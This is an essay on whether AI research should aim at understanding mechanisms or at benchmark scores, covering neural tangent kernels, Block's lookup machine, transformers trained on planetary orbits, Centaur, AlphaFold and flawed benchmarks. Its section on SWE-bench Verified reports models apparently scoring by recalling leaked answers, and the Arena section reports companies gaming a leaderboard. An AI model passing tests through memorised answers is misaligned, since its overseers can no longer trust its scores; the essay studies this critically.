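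One of his examples concerns the width of a neural network, the number of units in each layer. Each training step on one example also changes the network's predictions for other examples, and a mathematical object called the neural tangent kernel records by how much. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. Mathematicians proved in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network it stays fixed. The network then behaves like a straight-line approximation to itself:

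*f*(*x*, θ) ≈ *f*(*x*, θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for the network's settings, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇*f* for how sensitive the prediction is to each setting.

No real network is infinitely wide, but if the idea holds, a real network should follow its approximation closely early in training. The match should be closer in wider networks and fade as the network learns new features.

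A toy network shows where this pattern comes from. Give it *m* hidden units, a single input of 1 and the output

*f* = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *aₘbₘ*) / √*m*

With one example, the kernel is a single number *K*, the average of *a*² + *b*² over the units. It determines how fast the output moves for a given error. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, a little calculus shows that *K*² − 4*f*²/*m* never changes. A network that starts with *f* = 0 and *K* = 2 therefore has

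*K* = √(4 + 4*f*²/*m*)

Early in training, *f* is close to 0, so *K* is close to 2 at any width. By the time *f* reaches a target of 1, *K* has risen to 2.83 in a network with one unit, but only to 2.01 with a hundred units and 2.0001 with ten thousand.

To test this idea specifically, researchers can train real networks of several widths, compute a linear approximation of each, and compare the predictions of network and approximation during training. Diaz-Rodriguez credits Lee and colleagues (2019) with doing this for several image-recognition networks and finding that the predictions matched early in training. If the wide networks had diverged from their approximations immediately, the idea would have failed, however well the networks scored at recognising images.

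Theories in this family have also been useful. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that work on infinitely wide networks lets researchers predict how the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) changes with model size. Engineers can then find a good value on a small model and avoid an expensive search on a large one. But engineers also improve networks by trial and error, as Shazeer did, and batch normalisation worked even though the people using it were probably wrong about why. Diaz-Rodriguez says that lasting progress in engineering depends on understanding mechanisms. His example supports the weaker claim that understanding sometimes saves a lot of trial and error.

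### Who can afford an experiment

Diaz-Rodriguez also thinks his scheme is fairer. Reviewers tend to expect large models and exhaustive comparisons, which favours rich laboratories over good ideas. He imagines a study of whether language models stick more closely to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. The study uses passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 200 private documents, and a few older models that anyone can download. A student could probably afford to run it. He argues that a reviewer who demanded the newest models would raise the cost without adding insight into the mechanism.

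That is true if the claim is only about the mechanism in those older models. But someone who wants to know about the systems people now use has to test them, or have a reason to expect the same pattern in them. The imaginary study also has a weak control. It attributes the effect to attention, the component that relates each word to the others, and tests this by comparing against an older type of network without attention. The two kinds of network differ in other ways, so the comparison could not show that attention was responsible.

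Diaz-Rodriguez also expects the objection that governments and universities should deal with inequality through funding and leave standards of evidence alone. He answers that standards which shut out many researchers are bad for knowledge as well as unjust. He may be right, but his answer supports cheap experiments more than it supports explanation. The contest to train a small language model on fixed hardware is cheap by the standards of large laboratories, and it is entirely about performance. Shared benchmarks, such as Highleyman's punch cards, have widened access too.

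### Findings that outlast the model

Biecek and colleagues hope that understanding will accumulate in a way that scores do not. Researchers lose interest in a model once another one beats it, even if millions of people still use it. They propose a discipline called "Model Science", in which researchers would study trained models as biologists study organisms. These researchers would check whether a model works, explore how it works, steer its behaviour without retraining it, and study how further training changes it. They would record what they found in shared catalogues of datasets, models and findings. Each entry might describe one finding about one version of a model and include the material needed to reproduce it. Biecek and colleagues cite the precedent of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that is widely used by security teams.

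Biecek and colleagues cite the patient H.M. to show that a single case can be worth years of study. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for over fifty years after an operation damaged his memory, and neuroscientists learned from his case what the hippocampus does. They could apply this to other people, who also have a hippocampus, but two neural networks need not share any such part. Biecek and colleagues make a better argument from the lineage of models. Developers have made more than 180,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, and a fault in a parent may pass to its descendants. With a catalogue that recorded lineage, people would know where to look. For a new model with no such ancestor, the old findings might still suggest what to check.

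Findings can also accumulate without explaining anything. Nguyen gives scaling laws as an example of knowledge that has held across many orders of magnitude. Engineers use them to predict a model's loss before training it, and they don't need to know why the laws hold. The laws describe a regularity that has not yet been explained, as Balmer's formula for hydrogen did when he published it.

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigour: conceptual (clear concepts), epistemic (sound scientific knowledge) and operational (making systems perform reliably). He says aeronautical engineers test machines whose behaviour a theory already constrains, whereas in AI testing substitutes for theory. This has worked because AI researchers can optimise the scores they use to measure progress, which doctors cannot do with patients. He does not treat understanding as a guarantee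 of success. People could follow every step of the early rule-based programs, but they performed badly outside narrow settings.

He expects operational rigour to be enough for much further progress in capability, but not for alignment, the problem of getting systems to serve human values. Alignment is different because it also concerns what systems must not do. One success can show that a system is able to prove a theorem, but no number of harmless conversations can show that it will never help someone make a weapon. The instrumental case for understanding is therefore stronger in safety than in ordinary engineering, where a shortcut that usually works is often enough.

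### Flexner and the radio

All these arguments promise a particular benefit, but Abraham Flexner, founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, argued that scientists should often not look for one. In "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge", a 1939 essay for *Harper's Magazine*, he recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner answered that Marconi had contributed almost nothing, because somebody was bound to invent the radio once James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations of electromagnetism and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves they predicted. He added that neither Maxwell nor Hertz had cared about practical uses.

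Flexner concluded that institutions should let curious people follow their curiosity, even if some of the money is wasted. Nobody in 1865 could have known that Maxwell's equations would lead to radio, so a funder who paid only for promising routes to better communication might have missed them. A laboratory that supports only research obviously relevant to next year's model may likewise miss whatever would matter most in ten years.

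Flexner's evidence is one-sided because he chose discoveries that had turned out to be useful. To know whether curiosity is a good investment, one would also have to count the research that led nowhere and ask what the same people might have achieved by aiming at something practical. Even if the investment is excellent, his examples defend curiosity by its usefulness. They show that people who ignore results often produce better ones, which gives someone who cares only about results a reason to fund them.

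Flexner himself denied that eventual use was the real justification for research, and thought a new scientific fact needed no more defense than a poem or a symphony. The story about Marconi doesn't support that belief. If machines could one day invent something as useful as radio without anyone first trying to understand something as basic as Maxwell's equations, the story would no longer be a reason to pay people to do research out of curiosity, though the comparison with a symphony still might be.

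## Whether a high score shows that a mechanism has been found

A system can correctly answer thousands of unfamiliar questions about planets or people without training having found the mechanism behind the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that shows why. This matters because most arguments for understanding assume that a laboratory can get excellent performance without it. Someone who wants performance to lead can question that assumption by arguing that a high score shows training has already found the mechanism, so researchers only have to read it off.

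### A machine that looks up its answers

Block was attacking the idea that any machine that passes Turing's conversation test is intelligent. His machine works roughly like this:

1. Programmers spend a very long time imagining every conversation a judge might start. For everything the judge could type at each point, they store one sensible reply.
2. When the judge types something, the machine finds the entry that matches the whole conversation so far and prints the reply stored there.
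3. It does this again for each new remark until the hour is up.

The machine would pass, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that AI research is where psychology was from 1913 to the late 1950s, when behaviourists refused to study anything except observable behaviour, and that better benchmarks will not help because they only supply more evidence of the same kind. The history partly counts against that conclusion, because psychologists who rejected behaviourism mostly went on measuring behaviour, such as errors and reaction times, but chose tasks on which rival accounts of the mind predicted different results.

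The usual reply to Block is that no real system could be such a table. Suppose the judge types 100 words in the hour, and 20 different words would make sense at each point. The table would need 20¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹³⁰, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model with a trillion parameters is tiny by comparison. If a system is much smaller than the list of questions it can answer, it must be using some regularity in them.

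Block knew that nobody could build his machine. It only had to be possible in principle to show that passing the test and being intelligent are different things. The reply that it can't be built is still a good answer to anyone who suspects that an actual model is only a table, but it rules out one mechanism and leaves many others possible. The two sorting procedures that van Rooij and colleagues described always give the same answers as each other, and neither is a table, since both are short and work on lists of any length.

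### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated claims from published research into formal logic to see how people get from a network's performance to a conclusion about the brain. A common argument goes like this:

1. If a network works the way the brain does, it will behave as people do.
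2. The network behaves as people do.
3. Therefore it works the way the brain does.

Inferring from a high score that a mechanism has been found is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed the street.

Inferring rain from a wet street is logically invalid, but a wet street is still evidence of rain. The strength of that evidence depends on how often streets get wet in other ways. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has a certain mechanism, and any network that has it would pass her test. If 90% of networks without the mechanism would also pass, a pass raises her confidence only to 53%. If only 5% of them would pass, it raises her confidence to 95%. So a high score can be strong evidence of a mechanism only if systems without that mechanism would probably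 fail the test.

### Learning from the study of infants

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers could learn to design such tests from psychologists who study infants and animals, who also can't explain how they solve a problem. One of her examples in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 keynote lecture, is a long argument about a puppet show.

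In 2007, psychologists reported that infants as young as six months prefer helpful characters. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants were then offered both shapes, almost all reached for the helper. The researchers had already checked some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement.

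In 2012 another group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. Perhaps the infants simply liked bouncing. Scarf's group rebuilt the show with the bounce in different places, so that the two explanations predicted different choices:

| When the climber bounces | Choice if infants like helping | Choice if infants like bouncing | What most infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
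| At the top, after help | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both scenes | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The original experiment corresponds to the first row, where both explanations fit. Scarf's experiment could show that bouncing was enough to explain the choices, but not that infants never care about helping. Kiley Hamlin, first author on the 2007 paper, replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's show had kept the infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper, which raises a more basic doubt about whether there was any preference to explain.

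Mitchell says that psychologists expect this kind of challenge, while AI researchers rarely attempt it despite a similar need. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she recalls a network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly by relying on rulers, which were more likely to appear in photographs of malignant lesions.

Her own group has tried two approaches with language models. In one, they asked models and people to solve coloured-grid puzzles and state the rule they had found. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, did so about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples without using the intended concept. This suggests that models may sometimes reach the right answer without the intended concept, but it isn't conclusive,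 because a model can state one rule and use another.

The other approach avoids that problem by changing the task. Mitchell and Martha Lewis asked questions like "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'pqrs' change to?" but used an invented alphabet with some letters in a different order. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. That is good evidence that those models had relied on something specific to the ordinary alphabet. It doesn't show what that was, and we can infer little from it about later models.

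### Orbits without Newton

It is easier to test for a mechanism when everyone already knows what it is. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on two masses and the distance between them:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

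Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It only had to predict the next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it had not seen. They then tested whether it had picked up Newton's law on the way:

1. They trained the network further to give the size of the force on a planet, using about 9,000 systems of two bodies, plus two examples from each of 1,000 test systems.
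2. They collected its predictions for other moments in the test systems.
3. A computer program searched for a short formula connecting these predictions to the true masses and distances. They ran the search on five different samples.

Each search found a different formula, and none found Newton's:

| Sample | The force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
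| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same at any distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple prediction method. The search then recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

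The control shows that the search can find the law when the predictions follow it. The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, though, because it was given only positions, and a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. The two examples from each test system partly make up for this. The masses stay the same within a system, so *F* × *r*² is constant, and a network that had learned Newton's law could calculate every other force from a single example. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about the masses. The resulting formula was *m*₁/e^*r*, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

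Researchers gave a smaller version of the test to three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions and ten force values, which were not labeled as forces, and had to predict the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training text.

The experiment shows what the network's earlier training had prepared it to learn. It can't rule out that the network already represented force to some degree, because further training might have failed to use that representation.

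Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on the board game Othello, and the results suggest how a system can predict so well without the full mechanism. The networks' first choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers retrained networks to report the whole board, the networks often got pieces wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. A system that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. Still, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. A transformer already trained on games learned to tell which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

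### When prediction did find the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's group had encoded positions. The group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other, and it had only partly done so. Without an accurate map of space, it could not work out distances, let alone an inverse-square law.

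Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so the networks would learn to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. To see what it had learned, they checked how well one weighted sum of its internal activity matched the force on the planet and how well another matched the dimensions of the ellipse. A perfect match scores 1.

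| Past positions available | Match with the force | Match with the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

It makes sense that two positions would favour Newton. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line and take only simple arithmetic, so the network mainly has to learn the pull of gravity. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2 and units in which *G* times the sun's mass is 1. The last term then has a size of 0.04 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 2, as the inverse-square law requires.

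So a network trained only to predict can encode Newton's forces. But nobody would have found that network by choosing the most accurate one, because the networks that were given 100 positions predicted better, and they had encoded Kepler's ellipses. Ellipses describe the orbits correctly, so these networks had found something real, but nobody could use an ellipse to predict what would happen if a second star drifted into the system. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian network by limiting it to two positions, because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also knew to look for force. Someone investigating an unknown law would know neither of these things.

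Their evidence also differs in kind from Vafa's. Being able to read the force from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it to make predictions. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, which would be a more demanding test.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even a test that covers every input may not remove the uncertainty. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that could be tested this completely. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture that shows everything the network does.

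One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while a program mutated the networks that drew them. After many generations, someone had bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, gave it random settings, and trained it in the standard way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

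The researchers could also draw each unit's activity across the picture. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear early, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contains a disorderly patchwork of patterns, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the last layer. Changing one setting in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture meaninglessly.

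This shows very clearly that differently organised mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Unlike Block's table, both networks exist, and they are the same size. It is less clear how far the result applies to large models, because Kumar and colleagues studied three pictures in depth, and the bred networks were produced in an unusual way, by people who kept choosing pictures that led to interesting variations.

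Their evidence about language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but its answers can't show whether it has one procedure for adding or several that all work.

If the outputs are the same, it is fair to ask why the difference matters. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that it matters when a network has to learn something new. They began with a V-shaped function:

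|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

A network built by hand from this formula has a single setting that changes the slope on both sides. Lehman and Stanley trained such a network to lower the slope gradually from 1 to 0.25 and raise it again, using examples from the right-hand side only. After 20 rounds the left-hand side was still nearly correct. The left-hand side deteriorated much faster in networks that had learned the function from examples.

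They then trained the skull networks on part of the picture, opening and closing the mouth 30 times. The bred network kept the rest of the face, while the conventionally trained one gradually lost it. The task may have favoured the bred network, since the researchers had made the open mouth by changing one of that network's settings, so they repeated the experiment with a different open mouth and a smaller nose, both drawn by an image-editing model. The bred network still did better, though not every edit they tried worked equally well. The advantage disappeared when they painted an X on one side of the skull, a change that no setting in either network was suited to produce.

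Standard training doesn't always end in a patchwork. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports getting partly organised networks from standard training by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others. The best number of layers for this differed from picture to picture. The paper's measure of organisation is crude, because it is the share of settings that can change while an AI model still recognises the skull, so a setting that does almost nothing counts as well organised.

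### A model of human choices

Planets and skulls are convenient cases because researchers know what a good mechanism would look like, but nobody knows that about human decisions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, which was made by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments.

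They held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices those people made. Its average score is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64%. The figure is 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments.

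Centaur also did well on experiments that were new to it. Its training data included a game in which people send spaceships to other planets to look for treasure, and it predicted choices in a version with magic carpets better than a specialised model did. In economic games, its accuracy was 64% for people's moves and 35% for those of an artificial player with matching statistics. These results make it unlikely that Centaur merely stores past answers, and suggest that it has learned something about how people in particular behave.

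Binz and colleagues present their work on Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they treat the match in behaviour as a sign that the model and the human mind share something underneath, an inference Guest and Martin criticise. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) thinks the work leads away from a theory of cognition, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". He notes that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an early draft but were more cautious in the published paper.

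Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on tasks where human limits should show. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, his group found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. They could also get it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time task.

These are good tests by the standard of the infant experiments, because a system with a memory like ours would fail to recall 256 digits. They are also fair, since Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as able to predict behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", which includes recalling digits. More training might well bring Centaur's memory score down to seven. That would improve the prediction, but it wouldn't explain why people stop at about seven, which is what a psychologist wants to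 know.

Binz and colleagues also found that the extra training made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting people's brain scans. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a brain and a model that respond to the same task will both carry information about it. One can therefore help predict the other even if they process the information differently.

Binz's own suggestions for using Centaur are more modest. He thinks researchers could try out experiments on it before recruiting people, and use it to develop theories. The paper demonstrates the second use with a task in which people choose between two products based on experts' ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory did not, and used them to improve the theory. In the resulting theory, people combine several rules of thumb. Shmueli recommended using accurate predictors this way,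 and the method works whether or not Centaur resembles a mind. Even *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which criticizes the model, describes the collection of experiments as a valuable resource.

### How a protein gets its shape

AlphaFold 2, a neural network, solved much of the problem that Marr had thought might have no compact theory, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It predicts a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence, but that prediction doesn't show how the chain reaches that shape.

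Cyrus Levinthal explained in 1969 why it is hard to work out how proteins fold. Suppose a protein is a chain of 100 links, each of which can take three positions. The chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be searching at random.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure using information that plays no part in physical folding. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, and it compares each new sequence with those of related proteins, often from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the related sequences provide clues about which parts end up together.

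*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared experiments on how proteins fold with the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and several other programs produce on the way to their answers. The shapes contained some information about the real process, but less than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. This shows that the steps of the computation don't match the steps of folding, though AlphaFold 2 may still have learned some other part of the physics.

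In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein without any information about related proteins, and it ranked them by quality as accurately as the best existing methods. They concluded that AlphaFold had learned an approximation of the energy that makes some shapes more stable than others. If they are right, training on finished shapes taught the network something about why a protein stays folded, though not how it folds.

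Changing the protein is a harder test. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, tried a few mutations known to disrupt folding, and AlphaFold 2 still predicted the normal shape. Similarly, according to Posner and colleagues, models trained on gene activity in single cells do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter interferes with a gene.

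AlphaFold 2 is much more useful for explaining what folded proteins do than for explaining how they fold. A biologist who knows a protein's shape can often say why a drug binds to it and which change to the drug would prevent binding. She can do this without knowing how the protein folded or how AlphaFold 2 predicted its shape, as long as the prediction is right.

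## Whether benchmarks misdirect research

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits. Its high score was accurate, since it could predict where a planet would go next, but the score did not show that it had failed to learn Newton's law. Some critics say benchmarks misdirect AI research because a field that looks only at scores can keep succeeding in this way without learning how anything works. Other critics think the scores are wrong, because tests do not measure the abilities they name or because competitors inflate their results. Better tests would fix wrong scores but would not explain how a system gets its answers, so the first criticism would still apply if every benchmark were accurate.

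### Tests and the abilities they name

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly. "Reasoning" and "safety" pose the same problem in AI. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school word problems, and a program marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the stored one. A model could lose marks for its formatting or gain them by having practised on similar problems, and neither would have much to do with reasoning.

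Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read them and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
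|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| A definition that people widely agree on | about 41% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Some evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The last figure is hard to excuse. A score of 80% on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point lead over a rival may be luck. Most of the papers did not help readers judge whether such a lead was real.

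The choice of questions can also mislead. Some benchmarks take problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

The review shows that many benchmark makers have not done the work needed to support their claims. Their tests may still work, since a test can measure an ability well even if nobody has defined the ability or checked that the test measures it. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

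There is a more direct way to check a test, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest model,

score on a test = loading × ability + error

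where the loading says how strongly the test depends on the ability. If scores and ability have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Mathematics tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If one of them correlates just as strongly with a spelling test, it is probably measuring something broader than mathematics.

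Some safety benchmarks seem to have this fault. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues of about 110 critical studies, cites evidence that scores on safety tests correlate closely with general capability. A company could then claim progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable. Critics call this "safetywashing".

### Competition for the top of the Arena

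In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results may be a fair guide to a school's teaching until the government bases school funding on them and teachers start drilling pupils on past exams.

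Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for this effect in Chatbot Arena, a website that had become the best-known ranking of language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On its scale, model A should beat model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

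Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. To measure the effect of this practice, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Under the Arena's rating formula, a model with a 17-point lead is expected to win about 52% of the time, so small chance differences can move a model several places.

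The more results a company can choose from, the more luck inflates its best score. Suppose every entry is the same model and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the study's margins imply. On average, the best of two scores will be 6 points too high, the best of ten 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and choosing the one that people prefer is ordinary product development. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is misleading, and outsiders cannot tell how large that part was.

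Arena's *Our response* disputes several of the study's claims and says the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. That is true if the site counts only votes cast after release. If it also keeps the old ones, a score that was 20 points too high by luck after 2,000 votes will still be about 10 points too high after another 2,000. The Arena agreed that when a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison thought the Arena's first reply had missed the main point, which is that the policy encourages companies to game the ranking. Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, though they say so openly.

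Another experiment in the study fits Goodhart's law better, because it involves training and not just luck. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks Arena rankings, but brought little benefit on other tasks. A company that did this would climb the ranking without making its model much better.

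### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench takes real bug reports from twelve open-source software projects. A model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix, which hidden tests check. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 good ones, which became SWE-bench Verified. Laboratories reported scores on it with almost every major release until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using it.

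OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. Engineers examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report.
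- In 26, the tests checked for things that the report left out. One report described a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other seven had a variety of faults.

If nobody could fairly pass those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that, and one way to score higher was to know the answers in advance. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the bug report did not, and linked it to a later release of the software.

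OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

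The audit covered problems that a strong model had trouble solving, so the other 362 probably have fewer flaws. OpenAI also says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Its history is good evidence that late gains on an old public test can be meaningless, but weaker evidence that the test sent research in the wrong direction, since models did become much better at programming in those years. OpenAI first noticed the leak because someone read how the model reached its answer, which no score could have revealed.

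### When the score becomes the goal

The companies in the Arena presumably knew the difference between a high score and a good model. "Value Capture", a 2024 paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the Google DeepMind researcher of that name), describes how people lose track of such differences. A person starts with rich values that are hard to put into words. An institution then offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the person comes to care about that instead. For example, someone who buys a fitness tracker to become healthier may end up caring about her step count, even when her knees hurt.

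Nguyen's argument goes beyond Goodhart's law. A teacher who drills pupils for an exam may still want them to learn, and can see that the drilling is not helping. Someone who has replaced her own values with a number has no separate standard for noticing that the number is misleading. She has also let whoever designed the measure decide what matters, and they designed it to be easy to count and compare across many people, not to suit her in particular.

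A student might enter AI because she wonders how children learn to speak, and five years later judge every week by whether her model's accuracy went up. A benchmark that measured progress more accurately would make her better at her job, but it would not revive her interest in how children learn. People who value understanding for its own sake would consider this a real loss.

It is hard to say how often benchmarks misdirect research. Church and Hestness feared something like this but did not measure it. The criticism of benchmarks suggests that many researchers have kept their own standards. More than half of the critical studies that Eriksson and colleagues collected had appeared since the start of 2023.

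### Ideas that need time

Researchers' need for jobs can also narrow a field, even if no one's values change. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarking had turned AI into an "epistemic monoculture". If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the best accuracy so far, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods", as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* quotes them. They note that several families of methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded soon after deep learning took off around 2014. They partly blame benchmarks, which suit methods that reliably improve with more data and computation.

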